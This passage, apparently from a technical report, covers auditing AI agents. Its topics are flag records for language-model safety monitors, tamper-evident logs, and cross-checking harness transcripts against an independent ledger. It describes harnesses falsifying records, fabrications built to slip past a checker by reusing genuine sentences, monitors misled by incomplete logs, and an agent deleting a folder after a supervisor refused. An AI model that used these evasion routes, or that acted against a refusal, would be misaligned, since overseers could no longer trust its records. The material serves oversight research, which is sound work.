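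The record should include the harness version, because even a well-designed harness can have bugs that leave events out of the log. UK AISI's change log for Inspect lists a fix for agent commands that bypassed transcript recording, and another for a bug that dropped one task's sandbox events when a different task suppressed its own. A log made before those fixes could be incomplete without any sign of a problem.

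*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, goes further in recording the environment. One agent plays the user, sometimes a hostile one, while the agent under test works with simulated tools whose state persists from turn to turn. It has 35 scenarios and 22 families of attack, and a run lasts 14.7 turns on average. The benchmark's software records each tool execution and the resulting change of state, so a reviewer can tell whether an agent sent customer data or only claimed to.

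The judging process compares each action with the policy and state that applied at that moment. The same email may be permitted on turn 4 and prohibited on turn 9 because the authorisation has expired or the recipient has changed. Automated checks use the recorded actions and permissions, language models judge what needs interpretation, and people review cases where the models have low confidence. The process labels each run as a safe completion, a correct refusal, an unsafe completion, an over-refusal, or "indeterminate" for runs cut short by a tool or infrastructure failure. In preliminary results for 13 models, the unsafe completion rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3.

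Asif and colleagues can record all of this because they built the environment. A firm whose agent uses outside services can rarely store the complete state before and after a call, and may have to make do with the part stored in its own systems.

An operator can test whether the stored state and tool calls are sufficient by running the calls again. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes software that reconstructs an agent's working files and environment from a trace and repeats the recorded tool calls in order. Another agent then compares each new result with the recorded one. A perfect score across all the calls means that the reconstruction reproduced every original result. A low score on a call points to a defect in the reconstructed files or environment, possibly because the trace omitted something the call depended on. The check works only for calls that are safe to repeat, so it should not be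 used on tx-23, where it would email the file again.

### Records of a model's life and records of a run

"Audit trail" can also mean the history of a model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that runs from the training data through adaptation and release to monitoring. The ledger contains technical facts, such as dataset versions and test results, and decisions, including who approved a release or waived a requirement, for what reason and within what limits. The paper also provides an open-source library for keeping such a trail.

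In one of Ojewale and colleagues' scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which model version was serving customers at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. The researchers observe that this information is often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

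A trail of this kind would not settle the flag on tx-23 because, as Nian and colleagues note, its event types include the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but not tool calls, retries or handoffs between agents. A run-level record may show that harness version 12 had no approval step, but not who released that version or whether anyone had agreed to drop the step. If the two records share version identifiers, a reviewer can trace the email to the harness version and then to the person who approved it.

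The second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues needs both a lifecycle trail and records of individual sessions. A health system suspects that an assistant for drafting clinical notes has delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. The lifecycle trail would show which version was in use and who had approved its wider rollout. The investigators also want to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with hardly any changes, which has to come from the session records.

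### When the logs are missing

People often copy an agent's text into a report or an email without the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can still work out which of several agents wrote which part. The method must be set up before the agents write. A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, from a set of probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that shifts those probabilities slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern in its text. An auditor who holds all the keys scores successive stretches of the text against every key and looks for where the best match changes.

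In tests with four to six agents and no logs or names available, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted for the task, reached 74% to 84%, and general-purpose language models working from the text alone stayed below 33%.

A second experiment used a different dataset to test a harder task: naming the agent responsible for a failure. With the agents' identities removed from the transcripts, the method named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the procedure for searching the transcript. Without the embedded patterns, the same procedures did so in 0% to 4.2% of cases. These results are not comparable with the earlier figures of more than 80%, which measure who wrote each token, also without names. On intact transcripts, the same procedures named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. Automated blame was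 therefore often wrong even with the identities in place, and without them it was wrong at least three times out of four, too often to justify suspending a particular agent.

The recovery method can't replace logging, because the operator must set it up in advance, giving every agent a key and keeping a register of the keys. Heavy rewriting wears the pattern away, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against attempts to forge or remove the pattern. The order of passages in the finished text may also differ from the order in which the agents exchanged messages.

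More fundamentally, the pattern can show only which agent wrote the text. In *Auditable Agents*, which draws on the same experiments and shares some of their authors, Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery can't check compliance with a policy or repair an altered record. If the firm had lost every log for 6 March and kept only the text of tx-23, the method might show that the document agent wrote it, but the recipient, the attachment and any grant would still be unknown.

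## Tying the detector's verdict to the passages it rests on

Even with a complete record of the run, a reviewer has to find out what the detector read before it raised the flag. An operator can make that possible by storing the flag as a separate record, with enough detail for someone else to trace how the detector got from the passages to its verdict.

### What a flag record contains

Suppose the firm's monitor is a language-model judge that reads the harness's transcript. A flag record for tx-23 might look like this, with invented details:

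| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag and time | F-118, 6 March 2026, 16:02 |
| Behaviour | tx-23: one email and one attached file |
| Claim | tx-23 violated P-7, version 3 |
| Detector | Approval monitor 2.4, with the exact release and settings of its model |
| Instructions | Full text of the judge's prompt, including P-7, version 3 |
| Score and threshold | 0.91; the monitor flags anything from 0.80 |
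| Input | Events 540 to 620 as the judge received them, with a hash of that text and the location of a stored copy |
| Cited passages | Events 608, 611 and 612 |
| Quoted text | 608: "No grant was issued, so I will ask in the chat." 611: "Confirmed: send." 612: the call to `send_email`, with recipient and attachment hash |
| Not visible to the detector | Grant log, gateway log, system prompt, contents of the attachment |
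| Rationale | "The agent sent the file after a chat confirmation, without a grant." |

The detector's version matters because a new model can change the verdict even if the prompt stays the same. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise revalidating the whole detector after its model changes. Their guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, comes from researchers at UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and elsewhere. Yin and colleagues treat the version as part of the result. If version 2.5 of the monitor later clears tx-23, the operator adds a second verdict and keeps the first.

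The hash must cover the text the judge received, which is rarely the whole transcript. Software may have dropped some messages, renumbered the rest, or split a long run into pieces. A hash of the transcript file would not reveal any of these changes.

The list of what the detector could not access is probably the most useful entry for a reviewer, because it shows that this detector never had the grant log.

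### Checking a quotation

A reviewer can check each cited passage in four steps:

1. Find the quotation in the stored transcript, at the event the flag cites. Software can do this, ignoring differences in spacing but nothing else.
2. Compute the hash of the stored input and compare it with the hash in the flag record. If they differ, nobody can show that the judge read the passage in this form.
3. Label the passage with its writer, such as the user, the agent, the harness or an outside document that the agent opened.
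4. Ask which part of the claim the passage supports, if any.

Dubois and colleagues report that language-model detectors sometimes claim to find content that clearly isn't there, and that making them cite the relevant passage reduces these false claims, though they don't say by how much. An invented quotation fails the first step. If the judge had quoted "grant request refused" and those words weren't in the transcript, the reviewer would discard the quotation. The email might still have broken the rule, but the flag would need other support.

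A real quotation may not support the verdict. The call at event 612 is in the transcript and shows where the agent meant to send the file, but it doesn't show whether anyone had approved the email. A text search can't detect this problem, so a person, or a second model whose work a person checks, has to compare the quotation with the claim.

The passage at event 608 is more misleading because it is genuine and directly relevant. But the agent wrote it, and may have misread the server's reply or never asked for a grant at all. The agent's sentence is evidence about the grant only when the server's log confirms it. Reviewers should be especially careful when another model has assessed such a passage, since *Hearsay* found that model readers overrate their evidence.

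No passage in the transcript can prove that a grant is missing. For this part of the claim, the flag record should cite a search and state which log it covered, the period and search terms, the result, and whether the log was complete. The server's log establishes that tx-23 violated P-7, but the judge's three quotations can't.

### How current tools link findings to messages

Inspect Scout, which UK AISI developed with the nonprofit Meridian Labs, runs detectors called scanners over stored transcripts. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* explains that Scout numbers the messages M1, M2 and so on before showing them to a judge. The default prompt asks the judge to explain its assessment and cite messages by number. Scout then converts each cited number into the identifier of the stored message. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant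 declines. The judge answers "yes" when asked whether the assistant refused, and cites M2. The saved result contains the answer, the explanation and a link to the assistant's message.

The link proves that M2 exists, but a reviewer has to read M2 to see whether it contains a refusal. The default prompt also specifies message numbers rather than quotations, so an operator who wants to search for exact words has to change it.

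Meridian Labs' *Results* lists what Scout saves with each finding, including the input, the scanner's source file and parameters, the answer, the explanation and the references. This covers most of what a flag record needs, but the list has no hash of the input, and a hash computed later can't reveal an earlier change. Anyone with access could also edit the source file after the scan. METR's *Running Scout Scans* shows one way to address this, using a configuration that takes its scanners from a tagged release, version 0.1.0.

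Scout also removes system messages by default, so a judge asked whether the agent ignored the operator's instructions may never have received them. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Scout splits a transcript that is too long for the judge into segments, which the judge scans independently. One way of combining the results is to return "yes" if any segment's answer is "yes". If a person's approval fell in one segment and the email in the next, the judge could flag the email as unapproved. The flag record therefore needs to identify the flagged segment.

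In Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, a query selects material from the stored runs, and each row of the result becomes one call to the judge, Transluce explains. If the operator keeps the query and the runs don't change, a reviewer can work out what the judge read. Operators can require citations in the judge's answer, and Docent turns those citations into links to the transcript. Transluce describes the plan of these steps as the audit trail for a finished report, but warns that a step can cite only the items it receives directly. A summary built from earlier summaries can't cite the original messages, so the reviewer has to go back through each step to find them.

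In Anthropic's Petri, an auditor model puts the model under test through a simulated scenario, and a judge model scores the resulting transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. HackerNoon, a technology site, reports that the judge first extracts highlights and citations, then bases its analysis on them. A reviewer can check those passages, but the judge also reads the rest of the transcript, which may influence the score.

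Labelling who wrote each passage takes particular care with Petri. Anthropic explains that the auditor can simulate tool results and "prefill" the tested model's reply, or write its opening words. A reviewer who relied on the label "assistant" might then attribute the auditor's words to the tested model. According to Meridian Labs' release notes (2026), Scout began in April to mark prefilled messages for its judges and to distinguish a model's reasoning from a summary of that reasoning.

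Dubois and colleagues checked one Scout scanner, which looks for refusals in cybersecurity tests, against a researcher's labels on 400 samples. The scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found. It chose the right label among four types of behaviour 99.0% of the time. Their guide names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the results to Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model they describe. Refusals are also fairly easy to recognise, and the test compared only labels, so it doesn't show whether the scanner cited the right messages.

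### A published study of 6,390 transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute documented its detector unusually well in a published study. It ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, and looked for problems that would make the test scores misleading. For part of the analysis, it gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether it contained a particular statement or its equivalent, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". GPT-4.1 had to label the statement present or not present, without discussion.

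The institute published the model's release date, the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. The labels come with no rationale to check, but each applies to a single message, which a reviewer can read. The team had first scanned whole transcripts and found that scanning single messages was more reliable. However, this meant the judge couldn't use anything outside the message. It also didn't read tool calls or hidden reasoning.

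The operator should also keep the prompt's instructions with the flag, because a reader can't tell from the label alone what it means. The prompt required GPT-4.1 to mark a statement as present even if the same message contradicted it. A label for "the task can't be solved" therefore means only that the agent wrote something to that effect, and doesn't establish that the agent had given up.

The team checked some of the labels by hand but did not measure an error rate, and it recommends proper statistical validation. But its most serious finding has evidence beyond these labels. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, had roughly 800 messages each, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A keyword search also found a standard refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts. The institute concluded that it couldn't judge B4's ability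 on tasks it had not attempted, a modest consequence that the evidence easily supports.

### When the judge gets an incomplete record

Giving the judge the grant log may not solve the problem with tx-23, because the log itself may have gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what judges do with an incomplete record. Their judges checked whether an answer cited a technical document that a newer one had replaced, so the test did not use agent transcripts.

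The documents were RFCs, the numbered papers that define internet standards. Their publisher records which RFCs replace which. For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues wrote one wrong answer, which cited the replaced document, and three correct answers. The first correct answer cited the new document, the second cited the old document on a date before its replacement, and the third cited a different document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and the newer document, but no sentence announcing the replacement.

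In some conditions, the judges also received a line from the publisher's record about the cited document. With a correct line, three judges caught all 48 wrong answers and the fourth caught 47, as a simple lookup would have done. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that for 24 wrong answers it listed the replaced document as "in force". They counted a catch only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. The table shows the catches on those 24 answers:

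| Judge | Texts only | Record line: "in force" | Record line: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record, and did so again when Shah and colleagues deleted a second random selection. Catches were well below the level for the texts alone even when the record read "no replacement recorded", which was true, so the drop didn't require a false statement.

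A warning helped three of the judges, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning also increased false alarms. With the texts alone, each judge wrongly reported six to nine of the 48 updated documents as replaced. With the "in force" line, which was correct for these documents, Claude made four such errors and the others none. With the warning, Gemini made six, GPT-5.5 eight, Claude seven and Gemma one. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other.

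The judges returned no finding for most of the missed answers, so a reader would have seen no sign of a conflict. When Shah and colleagues added a code for "the record and the evidence disagree", Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 answers, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. An operator who wants to know about such conflicts should give the judge a way to report them, but can't assume the judge will use it.

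The experiment covers four judges and one collection of documents, so the rates may not carry over to safety monitors. If the tendency does carry over, a grant missing from the firm's log would make an approved email look like a breach, whereas the replacements missing from the RFC record made wrong answers look correct. A judge that relied on the server's damaged log might report tx-31 as a violation, when the right verdict is "undecidable". The flag record should therefore contain any log extract the judge received, with a note of known gaps.

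### Separate evidence for each part of a claim

The claim about tx-23 has three parts: the email left the firm, it carried an attachment, and no valid grant covered it. If a flag puts all its citations in one list, the reviewer has to work out which passage supports which part. Yin and colleagues would link each piece of evidence to the claim separately, with its location, the value the checker took from it and how that value bears on the claim. For a misreported score, a reviewer would see the claimed 87.4 beside the 84.7 in the results table without reading the run.

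Each link can fail without affecting the others. If the quotation at event 608 proved useless, the evidence that the email left the firm would still stand. Yin and colleagues also require the record to keep an event's entry when someone removes its private content. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't tell a confidential attachment from one that nobody had logged.

Recording this much about every step would take a lot of resources, so they suggest tiered logging. Most artifacts get only an identifier and a hash, selected claims get full links to their evidence, and auditors can request further detail. The firm might store hashes for internal notes and full links for every flagged email. The last tier is the weak point because the firm would have to keep the underlying files for as long as it might need to investigate.

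### Reasons that may not explain the score

A judge's rationale is more text that the model generates from the same input, and it is not guaranteed to name what determined the score. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking for the explanation before the grade, which they say makes the stated reasoning more faithful. The score can then draw on the explanation, but it can also depend on anything else in the input. They also note that model graders may favor longer answers or answers from similar models, and a judge's rationale is unlikely to mention such a bias.

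Shah and colleagues' results suggest a similar gap. When the judges had only the texts, every updated document they wrongly reported as replaced had nearly the same title as the newer one. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements with matching titles but only two of 15 with different titles. It gave "replaced" as its reason each time, but its success depended heavily on how alike the documents looked. Shah and colleagues stress that this part of the analysis was unplanned, and in this collection a shared title often does mean a replacement.

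An operator can test a rationale by deleting the cited passage and running the judge again. If the flag on tx-23 still scored 0.91 without event 608, that passage wasn't necessary for the score. An agent's written reasoning about its own actions may likewise not reflect what produced them. A rationale is useful to a reviewer because it points to passages, and the case against the email should rest on what those passages establish.

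A detector that gives no rationale can still produce a usable flag. A keyword rule can store the phrase it matched and the message that contained it, as a sample scanner from Meridian Labs does. For a trained classifier, the operator can store the exact input, the classifier's version, the score and the threshold, and anyone with the same version can check that the input produces the same score. Scoring each message separately, as UK AISI did with its judge, also narrows the flag to a single message, which a person can read quickly. For an anomaly alarm, the operator can link the alarm to the baseline period and to the events that departed from it.

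These records can show that the classifier gave this message a reproducible score of 0.93, but they don't prove that the message broke P-7. That still depends on the recipient, the attachment and the grant log.

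## Showing that a record is unaltered and complete

A verdict on a flag depends on records such as the firm's grant log, so a reviewer needs evidence that these records are complete and that nobody has changed them since they were written. Cryptography can provide good evidence that records are unaltered, as long as somebody outside the operator's control holds a small piece of that evidence. It can't provide evidence that they are complete, so the reviewer also needs a second record from a different writer.

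### A hash chain on three entries

Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete a folder, a supervisor refuses, and the agent deletes the folder anyway. The harness logs these events in a hash chain, where each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. With H standing for a hash function such as SHA-256, the hashes are:

h1 = H(entry 1)

h2 = H(entry 2, h1)

h3 = H(entry 3, h2)

In the table, invented four-character strings stand in for the real hashes, which are 32 bytes long.

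| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to delete the folder | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Supervisor refuses | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Agent deletes the folder | b402 | 59da |

Suppose somebody later changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 is now, say, e83f, but entry 3 still contains b402, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also produces a mismatch.

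The last entry has less protection because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at every position except the final event.

These edits left the later hashes as they were. A more careful forger would also put e83f into entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash, and the whole chain would then verify with the supervisor's approval in it. Even a long log can be rewritten quickly. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype takes about 48 microseconds to record an event with its chain hash, so rewriting a million entries at that speed would take less than a minute.

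### Signatures, timestamps and outside checkpoints

A digital signature makes a record harder to rewrite. The writer signs each entry, or the latest hash, with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can recompute the hashes but can't sign them. However, the operator has the private key, and an intruder who has taken over the machine may have it too.

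Auditors also have to get the public key from a source they trust. Otherwise, a forger could sign a false log with a new key and store the matching public key next to the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a verifier that accepts only keys the auditor obtained independently.

A timestamping authority is an outside service that signs a hash of the log together with the time the hash arrived. The signature proves that the hash existed by then, so somebody who rewrites the log a week later can't give the new version the old timestamp. It doesn't prove when the logged events took place or that the entries are true.

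A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash held by another party. If an auditor received 59da on the evening of the deletion, the auditor could show that somebody had changed the log, because the forged chain would end in a different hash. The law firm in Zhao's case had no checkpoints, so even with valid signatures on the agent's log, nobody could rule out that the firm had rewritten the whole chain.

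Checkpoints also expose an operator who keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people. Both versions are valid chains that share a beginning, so checking either one alone cannot reveal the split. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such forks at ten positions and detected none until they compared the logs with outside checkpoints, which exposed all ten. An operator could also restore an older copy of the log that lacks the latest entries. Beshane's system, which has no outside witness, does not defend against this.

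A checkpoint protects only the entries written before it. If an intruder takes over the machine and writes false entries, the next checkpoint will cover them like any others. A checkpoint also doesn't contain the entries themselves, so if the operator loses the log, the hash proves only that a log existed.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a plain hash chain against a checkpoint, an auditor also needs all the later entries, or at least their hashes. This check takes much less data with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the log writer hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains.

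In a log of four entries, the root combines one hash for entries 1 and 2 with another for entries 3 and 4. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root in the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

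The computation is cheap. Beshane built and signed a tree over 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checking one proof took about 4 microseconds.

Merkle trees are useful for a law firm because an auditor can verify one email's entry without reading the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event's content under its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. This works only while the operator controls disclosure. If a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can read every event in it.

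The parties still have to choose who holds the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Parties who can agree on an intermediary in advance may do better with a timestamping authority or a transparency log, an append-only public log run by a third party. A public blockchain is for parties who haven't agreed on an intermediary.

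The blockchain option can be inexpensive. At assumed fees, storing a root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one event per second, up to the last 100 seconds of the log would be open to rewriting. Storing a root for every ten events would reduce that to ten seconds and cost about $23 on the cheaper network. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not build the alternatives for comparison. A firm could probably get most of the benefit by emailing its auditor one root a day, if it can accept leaving the current day's entries unprotected.

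### When an entry counts as saved

All of this assumes that the entry reached the disk. The operating system may hold a new log entry in memory before writing it to disk, and a crash during that time erases the entry. An agent that crashes its machine could therefore erase the record of the command that caused the crash.

Beshane points out that a system can't guarantee that evidence will survive a crash if it answers a request before storing anything. Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks each request against a policy and returns the decision with a signed receipt. The receipt identifies the request and its record, gives the record's sequence number, and shows whether the system had stored the record when it issued the receipt. The operator can choose whether the system waits for storage before answering.

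Waiting for storage makes recording much slower. On one Apple M4 Pro machine with four parallel workers, the policy check alone took about a microsecond. Writing a signed record without waiting for storage raised the median to 141.9 microseconds, at 27,193 requests per second. Waiting for storage raised it to about 16 milliseconds and reduced throughput to about 242 requests per second. Much of the 16 milliseconds was queueing, because the system writes one record at a time to keep the records in order. With a single worker, the median was about 4 milliseconds.

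The figures come from one author's tests of one prototype on one computer. The tests were more careful than those of an earlier version, which logged in the background and whose released software did not match its claimed performance. For most agents, 16 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model takes to write its next step. Operators can probably accept waiting for an entry to reach the disk before an agent sends, pays or deletes anything, and let less important entries be stored later.

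The receipts also make it harder to lose records without anyone noticing. If a write fails, the system stops instead of skipping a sequence number, and after a restart it rejects any log with missing numbers. A client who has kept a receipt can demand the matching record. These checks don't detect software that bypasses the recorder, because it gets no receipt and leaves no gap in the log.

### Why a seal can't reveal a missing event

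A seal is a checksum, hash chain or signature that exposes later changes to a record. Suppose the harness in the deletion example never logged the supervisor's refusal. It could still chain the request to the deletion, sign both entries and send the final hash to an auditor within the minute. Every check would pass even though the refusal was missing from the log.

Zhao proves the general point with two corollaries of the same-records lemma. The coverage corollary concerns claims that every action met a policy. Suppose the agent could, in every possible history, have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records the reviewer reads. Then no sound rule can return "supported" for such a claim.

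The integrity corollary extends this to sealed logs. Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries do not help detect an omitted action, because leaving it out changes none of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit and say their recorder does not try to provide completeness.

Seals are still useful because an operator has the strongest motive to edit a log just after a flag draws attention to it, and a checkpoint made before the flag guards against that. But a reviewer has to check sources outside the log to confirm that nothing is missing.

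### Reading two logs in both directions

A second writer is a party that the audited system does not control and that keeps its own record of the same events. Suppose a file server logs deletions independently of the agent. The agent's log lists the deletion of files A, B and D, while the server's log lists A, B and C. Checking the server's entries against the agent's log shows that the agent's log omits C. Checking in the other direction shows that the server has no record of deleting D, which suggests that somebody fabricated that entry. If somebody had changed an entry in the agent's log, both checks would find a mismatch, because the original would be missing from the agent's log and the new version would be missing from the server's.

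A reviewer who compares the logs in only one direction will miss either omitted or invented entries. Zhao assumes that nobody invents entries, so the coverage argument requires only a search for omissions, but a real harness may both omit and invent entries.

### What agent frameworks keep

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Three have an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, in one case with a checksum. The other thirteen have no such log.

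A language model produced the verdicts and had to cite a file and line for each one. A model from another company matched it on fifteen of the sixteen and, like the first, found no framework with an outside record. People checked a sample of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit does not cover closed products or gateways that operators add themselves.

To test whether a hash chain would reveal falsification, Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement, which the model never wrote, that the model had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever aider had written.

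Records can also lose content even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It also drops replies that contain an argument it doesn't accept. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records lacked at least one tool call, and 37 of the 412 calls were missing altogether. A rejected call may be the only evidence for a safety flag that an agent tried to do something forbidden.

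Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, and nothing in the 33 records distinguished them from the rest.

### What readers notice

A careful reader might be able to spot a false record without a second record to compare it with. Dai and colleagues tested this with five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, each involving a software fault. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, giving 140 "primary" runs. Three models then read the records and had to identify the fault and quote their evidence. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both of which came from outside the harness.

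A fixed rule then identified who wrote each quoted passage. A citation counted as corroborated if it relied on something other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it includes tool output that the harness recorded. The models also labelled their own citations, so their labels can be compared with the rule's.

In a further test, Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records. They gave the readers the altered and original copies in separate sessions.

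| Reader | Named the fault | Citations corroborated, by its own labels | Citations corroborated, by the rule | Altered copies it called altered | Clean copies it called altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panels | 11 of 14 runs | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

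The records clearly helped, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But all three overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points, and only 16% to 22% of their citations relied on material from outside the harness. Claude had also driven the agents in these runs, which could have helped it. When DeepSeek or GPT-5.5 drove the agents instead, Claude named the fault in 83% and 88% of runs respectively, so any advantage was probably modest. Its overrating was larger on the GPT-5.5 runs, at 30 points.

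Gemini caught most of the altered records but also called two in five clean records altered, so its reports of alteration were weak evidence. Claude distinguished the two better but missed half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues had refined the alterations until Claude, shown both copies side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. DeepSeek still could, picking correctly in 61% of pairs.

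The readers were especially poor at detecting omissions. Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts. Claude answered no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and for 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek answered no for 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and for 11 of 14 honest ones, so it rejected honest records more often than incomplete ones.

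Invented text was easier to catch, but only when the question raised doubts about the record. When asked whether the record was faithful, Claude objected to the invented test report in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented report as the agent's own words every time. A safety monitor that reads the harness's transcript will probably also accept it as accurate, because the monitor's instructions usually concern the agent's conduct.

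### What a second writer finds

Dai and colleagues then built a second record, a ledger kept outside the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply to the ledger, and a separate logger adds every process that starts and every file that changes. Software splits the harness's own record into units, such as one piece of the agent's text or one tool result, then checks the units against the ledger and the ledger against the units. It makes exceptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

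| Test | Falsified or altered records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider's falsified runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Primary runs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| Held-out records from runs with DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exceptions fixed in advance |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

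The held-out result needs some caution because of its 37 false alarms. Most had the same harmless cause. A harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it. Dai and colleagues had made an exception for this in one record format, and they extended it to two others after reading the records.

The GPT-5.5 runs are stronger evidence because the researchers committed every rule and exception before those records existed. The zero in the last row covers only the search for additions and changes. The search for omissions produced findings on 15 of the 84 clean records, all of them tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different task, the software flagged every one, so the rules were not too lax to detect anything.

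They later ran two more harnesses under the same rules. The software flagged none of 56 clean records and found 52 of 56 alterations. The second count would have been 47 without a correction made to the scoring script after the results were in.

An adversary who knows the rules can evade the software better than a script can. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and asked it to insert 100 fabrications that the software would miss. The software caught the 65 that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the ledger, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere there. A harness could exploit this by copying an early "all tests pass" to the end of a run in which the tests later failed. After a one-line repair, a stricter version of the check caught all 50 fabrications in the second round, but the stricter version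 also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues made failing tests look like passes before the results reached the model or the record, so the proxy copied the false results into the ledger. The logger on the machine had recorded the test process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. This revealed the tampering in all 11 runs where the test had failed, and the logger raised no alarm in 14 runs without tampering. A second record of the conversation alone would have missed all 11 cases.

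### Where a second writer can sit

The best place for a second writer depends on the claim being checked. The law firm's promise about emails needs two such writers, with the mail gateway recording deliveries and the authorisation server recording approvals. Zhao proves in a matching corollary that no sound rule can return "supported" if only the agent's side recorded a person's approval of an action, or if the independent record omits a detail the policy requires, such as the recipient.

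A sandbox like the one in *Hearsay* suits coding agents because they mostly run commands and change files. It would be much less informative about an agent that works through outside services. The sandbox could record that the agent asked a bank's website to make a payment, but checking whether the bank made it would require the bank's records.

The model provider may also have a copy of every request and reply, which the operator can't alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. But for the two harnesses they added later, which receive replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Provider copies also cover only the conversation with the model, so they would include any false information the harness sent it.

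Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each type of consequential action and routinely comparing the records. This seems better than waiting for a flag, because routine comparison would have revealed SWE-agent's dropped calls long before anyone needed them as evidence.

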